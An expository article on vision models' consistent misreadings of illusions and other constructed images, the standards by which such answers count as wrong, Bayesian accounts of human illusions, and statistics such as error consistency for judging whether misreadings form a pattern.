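# Consistent misreadings of constructed images by vision models: how to tell errors from principled coding

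## Vision models, constructed images and consistent misreadings

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input. Some vision models return a category label and others a sentence. Researchers test both kinds with constructed images, which are built or altered to test one property of a viewer. Optical illusions are the oldest examples. On many constructed images, a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. The model may simply be failing consistently, or it may represent images by an orderly scheme that works well on other images but fails on this one. The wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and both can be true.

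The Müller-Lyer figure, which dates from 1889, shows two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft like arrowheads, and on the other they spread outwards like tails. Most people see the line with the tails as longer. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on newly drawn versions of this figure and 24 other illusions. One question was which line looks longer. When Sonnet named a line instead of answering "same", it almost always named the one with the tails.

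If a model answers "top" once, and the top line has the tails, the answer could have several explanations. The question may have prompted it by asking how the lines look, because the top line does look longer to people. Watanabe's models almost never gave the illusion answers when asked which line is *actually* longer. The model may also be guessing because it cannot resolve lengths at that size, or it may favour the word "top" for any pair of lines. It may have matched the drawing to a famous figure and repeated what textbooks say about it, the possibility raised in the title of *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026). Or it may have used a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the property under test. The tails make the whole figure wider, so a model that compares overall width would pick the line with the tails without measuring either shaft.

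Another possible explanation is that the network registers length in a regular way that includes whatever lies near the ends of a line. This could work well on ordinary pictures but overestimate the length in this one. Like the other explanations, it leads to the answer "top", and in practice it is hard to distinguish from a comparison of overall widths. Much of the work on misreadings addresses this difficulty. A misreading is an answer that differs from a benchmark's key or from the physical fact, whatever the cause.

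### How an image becomes an answer

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for each colour channel at each pixel. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of earlier layers. Training sets the weights that govern these computations, and the weights then stay the same for every image. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular image are the network's internal activity. Part of that activity may rise and fall with some property of the image, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur. Researchers call such a property a feature, and use the same word for the number or list of numbers that represents it. A code is the regular way internal activity represents a property. For example, a network has a code for length if its activity shifts steadily in one direction as a line gets longer.

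Convolutional networks, the older design, slide small filters across the image. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that combine vision and language, writes the output of one filter at position (i, j) as

F(i, j) = σ((K ∗ I)(i, j) + b)

Here I is the image, K the filter (a small square of weights), b a constant and σ a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The outputs at all positions form a feature map. Because the same filter is applied at every position, a vertical edge produces much the same response anywhere in the picture. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to parts of objects. Networks built for classification usually average each feature over the whole map at the end, which loses much of the information about where things are in the picture. Naming a cup requires little of that information,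 but telling whether the cup stands left of a book depends heavily on it.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and image patches in a vision transformer. The network flattens each patch and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector. An image of H by W pixels, cut into square patches P pixels wide, gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of all the others. The two ends of a long line can therefore affect each other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network combines distant parts of the image only after several layers. Because the sequence alone doesn't specify how the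 patches were laid out in the image, the network adds a learned position vector to each one. These vectors carry no information about two-dimensional position at the start of training, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out.

Unlike either of these designs, CLIP needs language. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, each a network that turns its input into a vector. Training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. To classify a picture, the user writes some candidate captions and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP can only rank the captions it is given, so it cannot answer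 "two lines of the same length" unless that caption is among them.

A vision-language model, or VLM, takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple early example, LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns the image into features Z, and a learned matrix W converts these into visual tokens, H = WZ, with as many dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens, then generates the answer one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the image and the text so far. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, then W together with the language model, and kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout. Other VLMs use more elaborate connections, but in this family of designs the language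 model receives the encoder's output and not the pixels themselves. A VLM can therefore misread a picture in at least two ways. The encoder may lose the relevant detail, or the language model may receive the detail and still generate an answer that doesn't match it.

What counts as an "answer" thus depends on the type of model. An ordinary classifier cannot take a question as input and has no label for "the top line is longer". *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, therefore trains decoders, which are small add-on models, to estimate the length of a line from the network's activity. In the training drawings, the fins are scattered around the canvas, away from the line. The experimenter then applies the decoders to the real figure and checks whether the estimate shifts. Any misreading found this way comes from the network and decoder together, so it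 is weaker evidence about the network than an answer the network gives unaided.

### Kinds of constructed image

What a constructed image can show depends on what its maker left alone.

| Kind | Example | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical illusion | Müller-Lyer lines | The length of the lines | The fins |
| Cue-conflict image | A cat's outline filled with elephant skin | One cue to the category (outline) | Another cue (surface texture) |
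| Counterfactual image | A blue strawberry | The object, its texture and shading | Its hue |
| Adversarial image | A photograph of a panda with faint, computed noise | What a person sees in it | Pixel values, in a pattern that alters the model's output |
| Scenes that differ only in a relation | A cup left of a book, a cup right of a book | The objects | Their arrangement |

*Illusions in Humans and AI*, a survey by Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), groups illusions into those of colour and brightness, geometry, depth and motion, plus a group that mixes several of these. Illusions are especially useful for testing because a ruler or a light meter can often establish the physical fact. Watanabe left out ambiguous figures and impossible objects because they have no single correct answer. The part of a figure that produces the effect, such as the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion, is called the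 inducer. A careful test includes variants of the illusion. The reversed image turns the inducer round so that it makes the other line look longer, and the matched control removes the inducer and keeps everything else.

Measurement can't settle whether the image of a cat with elephant skin should be labelled "cat" or "elephant". The image contains both a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, and the usual answer key counts "cat" as correct because people tend to go by outline. A model that answers "elephant" has departed from a convention about which cue should take priority. That may be a serious defect in a model meant to recognise animals, but it is a different kind of error from getting a length wrong.

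The blue strawberry comes from *Pixels Versus Priors* by Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025). They chose objects with a well-known colour, picked a new colour that a VLM had treated as unlikely for the object, and changed the hue only inside the object's outline. The correct answer then depends on the wording of the question as well as the picture. It is "blue" for "What color is this strawberry?" and "red" for "What color are most strawberries?"

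Unlike other constructed images, adversarial images target a particular model. The maker searches for a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but moves the model's output as far as possible. The resulting image therefore affects that model by construction, whereas an illusion drawn for people may or may not affect a network. Yang and colleagues count this sensitivity to single pixels among the illusions peculiar to AI. Researchers disagree about whether the added patterns are noise or a real signal that people don't use.

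A relation holds between things in an image, such as *left of*, *inside* or *same as*. A model that detected only which objects are present would give the same answer for a cup left of a book as for a cup right of it, so such pairs help test whether a model also detects relations. Golovanevsky and colleagues made something similar for size. They drew a fly larger than a strawberry and stood both on a dashed line so that the size difference would not be mistaken for a difference in distance. Changing a relation always changes something else in the image too. Enlarging the fly makes it cover more patches, and swapping the cup and the book moves each to different patches. A tester therefore needs many pairs, with different objects in different places, before attributing a change in the answer to the relation.

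### Four claims about a misreading

Going from "the model gets this wrong" to "the model has its own principled way of seeing" involves at least four claims: that the answer is wrong, that it is consistent, that the model has an orderly code for the property in question, and that this code is principled. Each claim needs its own evidence, though a discussion can easily move from the first to the last in a few sentences.

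One answer checked against an agreed standard is enough to show that a model is wrong, but showing that it is consistently wrong takes repeated trials. Watanabe gave each model every combination of image and wording sixteen times in each setting. If a model had been shown two equal lines and called the top one longer eight times and the bottom one longer eight times, it would have been wrong every time, but its errors would have had no consistent direction.

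Consistency doesn't establish a code either. The "rotating snakes" are a still picture of rings that seem to turn, in a direction that depends on the order of their light and dark segments. Haiku named the same direction whichever way that order ran, so its answers were about as consistent as possible but carried no information about the segments. A preference for a particular word would produce the same pattern of answers, and so would recall of a familiar figure. For example, people see a triangle in the Kanizsa figure only when the notches in its discs face inwards, but both models reported a triangle in most of the controls, which had the notches facing outwards.

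A principled code must serve the model's task across ordinary images and make the model's misreadings predictable. An orderly code can meet the second condition but not the first. For example, if a network learned about length from drawings in which longer lines were always thicker, its activity might follow thickness smoothly. Anyone who found this out could predict that the network would read a short, thick line as "long". But the code would fail on lines whose thickness had nothing to do with their length.

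The condition about prediction can fail too. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a short slanting line that, if extended, would hit the topmost of eleven dots. People tend to choose a dot much further down, and so did all five VLMs in the study. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the one model whose internals the team could examine, simple readouts recovered the line's angle from the vision encoder with an average error of about two degrees. The encoder therefore has an orderly code for angle, but the wrong choice does not follow from that code, and the team traces the error to late layers of the language model. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers detected a representation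 inside a network that did not show in the network's behaviour.

The best early case for a principled code concerns brightness and colour. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained for basic visual tasks on natural images are misled by brightness and colour illusions. They interpreted this as a by-product of keeping errors small on natural images. For example, a network that restores noisy photographs does better on average if it uses the surroundings to estimate each spot, but in an illusion the surroundings make the estimate wrong. Some accounts similarly explain human illusions as the result of sound inference. But Gomez-Villa and colleagues also warn that a network's response can differ significantly from a person's, so resemblance to human error is a poor test of whether a code is principled.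 Even if the code is principled, a network that reports different luminances for two equally luminous grey patches is still wrong.

A good test using the Müller-Lyer lines would check both the direction of the error and how its size changes with the angle of the fins. *MindSet* describes a human-like response as one that overestimates length with outward fins, underestimates it with inward fins, and is further off as the angle of the fins becomes more acute. A model that merely repeats what people say about the figure could easily get the direction right, but it would be less likely to get the effect of the angle right.

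## Setting the standard by which a reading is wrong

Suppose two striped patterns drift across a screen at the same speed, one in strong black and white and the other in faint greys, and a viewer says the faint one is slower. Judged by the patterns' actual speeds, the answer is false. But *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) reviews experiments in which the fainter pattern consistently appeared slower, so the answer is correct if the question was which pattern *looks* slower. And if a faint pattern gives poor evidence of its speed, and slow movement is more common than fast, a low guess may be the best available estimate of the actual speed.

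There are at least four standards for judging an answer: the physical fact, how the image looks to people, what the question asks for, and the best estimate from uncertain evidence. They often agree, but tend to conflict on constructed images.

### Four standards for one answer

The physical fact is usually easy to establish, because whoever drew the figure knows the length of each line in pixels. It is harder to establish when the drawing shows a scene. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a picture of several cars at different distances, each covering the same area of the image. An earlier benchmark counted "all the cars are the same size" as the correct answer to "Which car is the largest?" That answer is right about their areas in the image, but in the scene the farthest car is the largest,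 because a distant car must be bigger than a near one to cover the same area. The drawing of a chequerboard with a shadow across it has the same ambiguity. Two of its squares are the same shade of grey in the image, but on a real board the square in shadow would have the lighter paint.

How an image looks to people is a fact about people, so a tester has to measure it for the particular drawing used. Shinozaki and colleagues showed their figures to 52 participants. One was a version of the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines normally look unequal because they lie between converging rails. Only 28.9% of participants saw a difference in this version, so the team dropped it. A model that answered "same length" would have matched most participants but not the textbook description of the illusion.

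Which of these facts matters depends on how the question is worded. Shinozaki and colleagues asked separately which features a figure has and which it appears to have, and a VLM can get one right and the other wrong. A benchmark that uses a single answer key for both questions is faulty. When a network takes no questions, the experimenter sets the question by choosing what to train the decoder on. A decoder trained on true positions estimates true positions, even if the experiment is about perceived ones.

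The best estimate depends on what the viewer could have known, including how noisy the evidence was and which values are common in the world, and on how serious each kind of mistake would be. The best possible answer can therefore still be false.

### Human illusions as sound inference

Weiss and colleagues argue that many illusions of movement are best estimates in this sense. They start from a problem that any visual system faces. Someone who watches a long, straight edge through a small hole can see only the part of its movement at right angles to the edge, because movement along the edge leaves the view unchanged. Each small patch of an image acts like such a hole, so each edge is compatible with a line of possible velocities, and the viewer has to combine the evidence from several edges.

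One rule is to pick the single velocity compatible with every edge, which gives the true movement of a rigid shape. Another is to average the velocities perpendicular to the edges, which often gives a different direction. People appear to follow each rule at different times. A thin rhombus moving sideways appears to move sideways at high contrast and diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move sideways at either contrast. A list of when each rule applies would not explain this pattern.

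Weiss and colleagues replaced the rules with one estimator, built on two assumptions: that measurements of the image contain random noise, and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. The second assumption is a prior, a distribution of how probable each velocity is before the viewer looks. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence:

P(v | I) ∝ P(v) ∏ᵢ P(Iᵢ | v)

Here v is the velocity, I the image sequence and Iᵢ its content near one location. The prior P(v) is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σₚ, and the measurement noise has standard deviation σ. For movement along a single axis, the most probable velocity works out as

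v* = −Σ IₓIₜ / (Σ Iₓ² + σ²/σₚ²)

where Iₓ is the change in brightness from point to point and Iₜ the change from moment to moment. Halving the contrast halves both, so the two sums fall to a quarter of their size while σ²/σₚ² stays as it was. The estimate therefore falls, and the fainter pattern comes out slower.

A simpler example shows why a sensible viewer would accept this bias. Let the viewer's measurement of a speed be 10, in any units, and let the prior have mean 0 and variance 16. If the noise has variance N, the best estimate is

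10 × 16 / (16 + N)

and its expected squared error is 16N / (16 + N), against N for the raw measurement. With N = 4 the estimate is 8, and the expected squared error falls from 4 to 3.2. With N = 16 the estimate is only 5, but the error falls from 16 to 8. The noisier the evidence, the larger the bias and the more the viewer gains from it. Going from 4 to 16 is also exactly what halving the contrast does in the velocity formula.

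The gain is an average over the speeds that the prior describes. For patterns that really move at 10, the same rule increases the error. With N = 16 it halves every measurement, so its estimates scatter around 5. Their mean squared error is 29, with 25 from the bias and 4 from the remaining noise, while the raw measurements would have had an error of 16. Under this prior, a speed of 10 or more in either direction turns up about once in 80 cases, so the rule seldom does this harm in ordinary life, but it does so every time in an experiment that shows only fast, faint patterns.

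The same reasoning explains the rhombus. The edges of the thin, faint one are nearly parallel, so they give little information about its sideways movement, and the prior favours the slower, diagonal velocity. The edges of the fat one meet at a wide angle and give much more. Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and the directions they reported shifted gradually from diagonal to horizontal, as the estimator predicts. The estimator also reproduced, at least in direction, earlier results on single gratings, moving lines and plaids (pairs of overlaid gratings). It fitted the measured effect of contrast on perceived speed poorly until the team added a function for how people register contrast. In a commentary in the same issue, Geisler concluded that these apparent quirks may be exactly what a rational perceptual system would produce.

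### A prior chosen to fit

Weiss and colleagues admit the main weakness of this argument. They had no direct evidence for the slow-speed prior or for their noise model, and they set the one free parameter, the ratio of σ to σₚ, by hand for each experiment. Critics can object that a suitable prior makes almost any answer optimal. In the example above, where a viewer measures 10 with noise variance 16, an answer of 5 is optimal under a prior with mean 0 and variance 16, but also under one with mean 2 and variance 9.6. Even an answer of 12 is optimal under a prior with mean 20 and variance 64.

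More conditions reduce this freedom. If the viewer also answers 8 when the noise variance is 4, only a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 16 fits both answers. This works only if the experimenter knows the noise variances, because multiplying all the variances by the same number leaves both answers unchanged.

The slow-speed account makes predictions that could have failed. Changing its free parameter by a factor of ten in either direction did not alter the pattern it predicted for the rhombuses, and no value of the parameter could make it predict that people would be more accurate about thin rhombuses than fat ones. This is decent evidence for the form of the account, but it doesn't show that slow movements are more common by the amount the account requires.

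To show that, the prior has to be measured without using the illusions. Weiss and colleagues suggest estimating it from movement in the world. *Optimal visual motion estimation in a natural environment* does something close to this for an observer's own rotation. It uses images and rotations recorded together, with a camera and a gyroscope carried on a long walk in the woods, to build the best possible velocity estimator. If an estimator built this way makes the same errors as people, the match can't be explained by a prior chosen to fit those errors.

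Weiss and colleagues also suggest comparing illusions within one person. If the free parameter is a property of the observer, people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint gratings should also misjudge the direction of certain plaids more than others do. Experimenters can also measure parts of the model separately. Another group used a different task to measure how each participant registered contrast. When they put the results into the slow-speed model, its predictions broadly agreed with the participants' judgements of speed.

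The objection should be easier to answer for a neural network, because an experimenter can measure the statistics of its training images and retrain it on images with different statistics. If the misreading comes from a learned prior, it should change in the predicted direction. A misreading that stays the same probably has another source, such as the architecture.

### Illusions as out-of-distribution errors

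On a related view, illusions are out-of-distribution errors, made on inputs unlike those that shaped the system. The system learned some regularity from ordinary experience, such as that a surface reflects less light in shadow than in the sun, and the illusion is an image where that regularity doesn't hold. This differs slightly from the slow-speed account, in which the viewer's prior is correct and the fast pattern is rare. But in practice, a test set of only rare cases is also out of distribution.

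The view explains why such errors are consistent and suggests that removing them could reduce accuracy elsewhere. A viewer who always trusted the raw measurement would stop underestimating fast, faint patterns, but in the example with noise variance 16, the average error on ordinary patterns would double from 8 to 16.

Failure out of distribution does not show that the system's code is principled, because a network that had learned to read thickness as length would fail there too. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to check whether the regularity the system relies on holds across the ordinary images it is meant to handle. Shadows darken surfaces nearly everywhere, but thickness correlates with length only in a badly made set of drawings.

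### Networks that learned illusions from ordinary images

If some illusions are by-products of learning from ordinary scenes, a network with the right training should acquire them without ever seeing one. Two studies from the late 2010s reported this. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) used PredNet, which predicts the next frame of a video from the previous frames. Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to refine its internal model. After training on ordinary video, PredNet was given still pictures of the rotating snakes. According to the National Institute for Basic Biology (2018), where the work was done, its output contained rotation in the direction that people see, and no movement for similar pictures that look still to people. This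 is much better evidence than a chatbot's remark that the rings turn, because PredNet produces images and has no text from which to recall the illusion.

PredNet's response only partly resembles people's. Discover's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us* explains that the snakes stop moving when people fix their eyes on one spot, but the researchers could not stop PredNet's in a comparable way. The human illusion depends on small involuntary eye movements, which PredNet does not make. It also depends on age. In one study that Discover describes, everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw the movement, compared with 16% of a group averaging 74, so there is no single way this picture looks to people. The video used to train PredNet also repeated frames by mistake, according to *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*,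 a note accompanying the released models that offers a model trained on a corrected version.

The larger difficulty is that no explanation of the human illusion has won general agreement, as Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*. Learning to predict video was enough for PredNet to produce something like the effect, but that can't establish that people see the snakes turn for the same reason. Skill at analysing movement doesn't guarantee the illusion either. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a substantial gap between people and networks that estimate motion between frames.

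Researchers at the National Institute for Basic Biology have since tried the predictive approach on Benham's top, a black-and-white disc that seems to show colours when it spins. They trained a network to predict the next frame of first-person videos of natural landscapes, and its predictions for the disc contained faint colours. The colours changed with the position of the disc's arcs and the direction of spin much as they do for people, according to Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026). These changes are stronger evidence than the colours alone, since a network that merely tinted flickering images would be unlikely to reproduce them.

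The other early study, by Gomez-Villa and colleagues, is on brightness and colour illusions. In terms of the Gaussian example, a network that restores noisy photographs takes its prior mean from a spot's surroundings and its measurement from the spot's noisy value, so its estimate of the spot moves towards the surroundings.

But this simple version predicts the wrong direction for the best-known brightness illusion. A grey patch on a dark background looks lighter to people, so their judgement shifts away from the surroundings. A different kind of inference could produce this effect. York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision* describes lightness constancy, the ability to see a white shirt as white in both shadow and sunlight. If a viewer takes dark surroundings as a sign of dim light, a patch that still sends a medium amount of light to the eye must be fairly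 pale. So "the network learned it from natural images" is too loose an explanation unless it predicts the direction of the error.

### Networks that keep to the true position

A study by a team at York University in Toronto, widely reported in October 2026, found the opposite, with people showing an illusion that the networks did not. After watching steady movement for a while, people see a stationary object as slightly displaced in the opposite direction. This motion aftereffect separates perceived position from physical position, because the object hasn't moved in the image. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) uses the aftereffect to compare people, macaques and networks. The study was published in *Current Biology*, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), but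 the numbers below are from the March 2026 preprint.

The test images were 40 greyscale pictures, each with an object such as a bear or a chair on a natural background. Participants watched stripes drift left or right for 30 seconds, then for 3 more seconds before each picture. They saw the picture for a tenth of a second and clicked where the centre of the object had been. A separate group of 22 people saw each direction, and another 35 did the task without stripes. On average, clicks landed 0.20 degrees of visual angle further left after rightward stripes and 0.13 degrees further right after leftward stripes. The pictures were 8 degrees wide, so the effect is small. Vertical positions did not change reliably.

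The team recorded from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area known mainly for recognising objects. They trained linear decoders to estimate the object's position from activity evoked by the pictures without stripes, then applied the same decoders to activity recorded after stripes. They also used decoders on the networks. The table gives the estimated horizontal position after leftward stripes minus that after rightward stripes, so a positive number is a shift in the same direction as in humans.

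| Viewer | What came before the picture | Difference in position |
|---|---|---|
| People | Moving stripes | 0.33° |
| Macaque cortex, through a decoder | Moving stripes | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a network for recognising actions in video | Moving stripes | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a network with feedback connections | Moving stripes | −0.0016° |
| Five single-image networks | Simulated fatigue of their units | −0.0002° to 0.0018° |

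In the macaque cortex, the shift after rightward stripes was 0.71 degrees. The shift after leftward stripes was only 0.14 degrees and was not statistically significant. The overall difference was in the same direction as in the human reports, but its size was different.

A network that processes single images has no memory of the stripes, so it has to give the same output before and after them. Yakubovskaya and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to work around it by making each unit's activity decay over time at rates taken from the macaque recordings. The decay weakened the signal but did not shift the estimated position. Only SlowFast and ConvRNN received the moving stripes, and ConvRNN had been trained on still photographs.

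SlowFast's shift is only about a seventeenth of the human one, but it is in the same direction and, given the spread across the 40 pictures, roughly five standard errors from zero. *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract on an earlier version of the work, reported that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the macaques'. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to take "video networks show no aftereffect" to mean that any aftereffect is small than that there is none.

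An independent study of another illusion supports the same conclusion. In the double-drift illusion, a small striped patch moves across the screen while its stripes drift at right angles to its path, and people who see it from the corner of the eye perceive a strongly slanted path. Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, found that the internal activity of video networks followed the physical path at every layer. The human brain, by contrast, can represent both the physical and the illusory position. *Neural basis of perceived position in the frame effect*, a brain-imaging study of another position illusion, reports that activity in early visual cortex carried information about physical position, while activity matching the illusory position emerged only in later areas. A claim about where a network "sees" an object therefore has to specify the layer.

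The York networks are right when judged against the physical facts. Spider's Web's *Pokazali to złudzenie ludziom, małpom i sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), a Polish report on the study, calls the AI paradoxically the more correct party. The networks are also right when judged on the task their decoders were trained for, which was to locate the object in the image. Their reading lacks nothing that a robot would need to pick the object up.

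The same networks are deficient if the standard is how things look to people. A model of human vision needs the shift, and so does a system that predicts what a driver will see on a display. Yakubovskaya and colleagues derived a transformation from the macaque recordings and produced the shift by applying it to the networks' features. This shows that the features can carry such a shift, but it is weak evidence about how a network might acquire one, because the shift came from the recordings.

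It is harder to decide whether the networks fall short of the best estimate, because that estimate depends on the viewer's own noise. In the example with a measurement of 10, a viewer with noise variance 0.16 should answer 9.9, so a network with sharp vision across the whole frame may be right to show hardly any illusion. Maechler and Soni tested part of this idea by blurring their videos to match human peripheral vision, and the networks still followed the physical path. This suggests blur alone doesn't make these networks combine position and movement as people do.

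There is even less evidence for the motion aftereffect. The York team suggests that such biases may help the brain keep perception stable while its input changes, but as Nautilus' *Human Vision Has Quirks That AI Can’t Match* points out, the study did not show that adding the effect would improve a network's performance. A direct test would compare how accurately two versions of a video network, one with the shift and one without, locate objects in ordinary moving scenes.

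## Measuring whether the misreadings form a pattern

When a model has to choose the longer of two equal Müller-Lyer lines, its errors form a pattern only if it tends to choose the same type of line. Choosing the line with the tails in 15 of 20 drawings is some evidence of this, because a model that guessed at random would choose it 15 or more times only about 2% of the time.

Asking about the same drawing repeatedly adds no evidence if the model always gives the same answer. Suppose a tester asks about each of 20 drawings sixteen times, and 240 of the 320 answers are in favour of the tails. That result would be almost impossible by guessing if the answers were independent, but if the model never changes its answer to a given drawing, the evidence is still 15 out of 20. Repetition helps when the tester changes something between repeats that could have caused the error.

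### What to repeat

| What the tester repeats or changes | Explanation that becomes unlikely if the misreading persists |
|---|---|
| The same image and question, several times | Chance in how the model picks its words |
| The wording, and the order of the options | A response to one phrase or one position in the list |
| The drawing, with new sizes, colours and positions | A quirk of one image |
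| The training run, from different starting weights | An accident of one run |
| The architecture | A peculiarity of one design |
| The training data | Something learned from one collection of images |

A classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so the first row matters only for models that generate text partly at random. The tests in the last three rows are the hardest to carry out because few people can retrain a large model. Testers usually compare models that others have released, and these tend to differ in architecture, data and size all at once.

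A misreading can be a pattern even if it doesn't persist through every change. If it appears in every redrawing but in only one architecture, it is a pattern specific to that architecture. If it disappears when the tester swaps the order of the options, the model is probably biased toward one position in the list.

The tester can check whether the model misreads the same images in every run and whether it gives the same wrong answer each time. These checks need separate measures because a model could misread the same ten cat images in every run but call them something different each time.

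### Error consistency

Two viewers can each classify 80% of a set of images correctly and fail on completely different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency that detects this. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters.

Both viewers classify the same images, and the tester marks each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Accurate viewers will often agree by chance, so the measure allows for the agreement expected from two independent viewers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

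expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the viewers agree exactly as often as independent viewers would, 1 if they are always right and wrong together, and negative if they agree less often than chance. Suppose two viewers are each 80% accurate on 100 images, with these results:

| | Second viewer right | Second viewer wrong |
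|---|---|---|
| First viewer right | 75 | 5 |
| First viewer wrong | 5 | 15 |

The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. Most of the 90% agreement comes from images that both viewers read correctly. The shared errors are more informative. Each viewer made 20 errors, 15 of them on the same images, whereas independent viewers would have shared about 4.

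*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to interpret kappa. Suppose the second viewer copies the first one's result on a random share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. The viewers above behave as if one had copied the other on 69% of the images, though neither needs to have done so.

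The same calculation can compare a model's answers under two wordings of a question, or from two training runs. A high kappa then means the model misreads mostly the same images each time.

### The uncertainty of kappa

A few images can change kappa a good deal. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new set of the same size from the original images, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They do this many times and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images. For the two viewers in the example, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.51 to 0.87 with 100 images and about 0.60 to 0.78 with 400.

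An interval that wide is about as large as the gap between people and machines in an influential 2021 comparison of 52 models, which used 17 ways of corrupting photographs. Klein and colleagues reanalysed it and confirmed the general gap between people and machines, but found that many of the differences between models were not statistically significant. A ranking of models by how human their errors are may therefore be mostly noise, even if all the models on it differ from people.

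Another problem is that unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can go. If a person is right on 95 of 100 images and a model on 55, they can agree on at most 60, even if the model misses every image that the person misses. The expected agreement is 0.545, so kappa can't exceed about 0.12. A low kappa here is weak evidence about whether the two fail for the same reasons. If one viewer makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is always 0.

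Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of human results that a model appears to copy, whatever the model's own accuracy. This is good advice for comparisons with people, but it favours difficult or degraded images, so the results may not hold for easy ones.

### Which wrong answer

Kappa, used this way, ignores which wrong answer a viewer gave. If one model calls a cat an elephant and another calls it a bottle, both are wrong and the pair counts as an agreement. A confusion matrix keeps this information. Each row is a true category, each column an answer, and each cell counts how often that answer followed. Here is an invented one for 150 pictures:

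| Picture shows | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Answer "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30 | 2 | 18 |
| Dog | 3 | 40 | 7 |
| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 48 |

The model misread 20 cats and called 18 of them elephants. But it almost never called an elephant a cat, and it called most of the misread dogs elephants too. A general bias toward the answer "elephant" would explain this about as well as trouble telling cats from elephants. Reading a confusion matrix therefore requires comparing each cell with both its row and column totals, and the same applies to confusions between relations such as left and right.

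Confusion matrices have the opposite weakness to kappa. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, they pool all the images in a category, so two models could have identical matrices and still misread different cat images. To find out whether two models make the same mistake on the same image, a tester can take the images that both got wrong and count how often the wrong answers match. With sixteen categories, each image has fifteen possible wrong answers, so two models that picked among them evenly and independently would match on about 1 image in 15. If half of each model's errors were "elephant", chance alone would produce about 4 matches in 15. Cohen's kappa can correct for these chance matches if the tester applies it to the models' answers instead of to whether they were right or wrong.

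### Texture and shape

The longest argument over a pattern of misreadings concerns cue-conflict images, such as the cat's outline filled with elephant skin. In 2018, Baker and colleagues made early versions of these images for *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They took 40 silhouettes, half animals and half manufactured objects, and laid the texture of a different object over each. The networks were strongly biased towards the texture.

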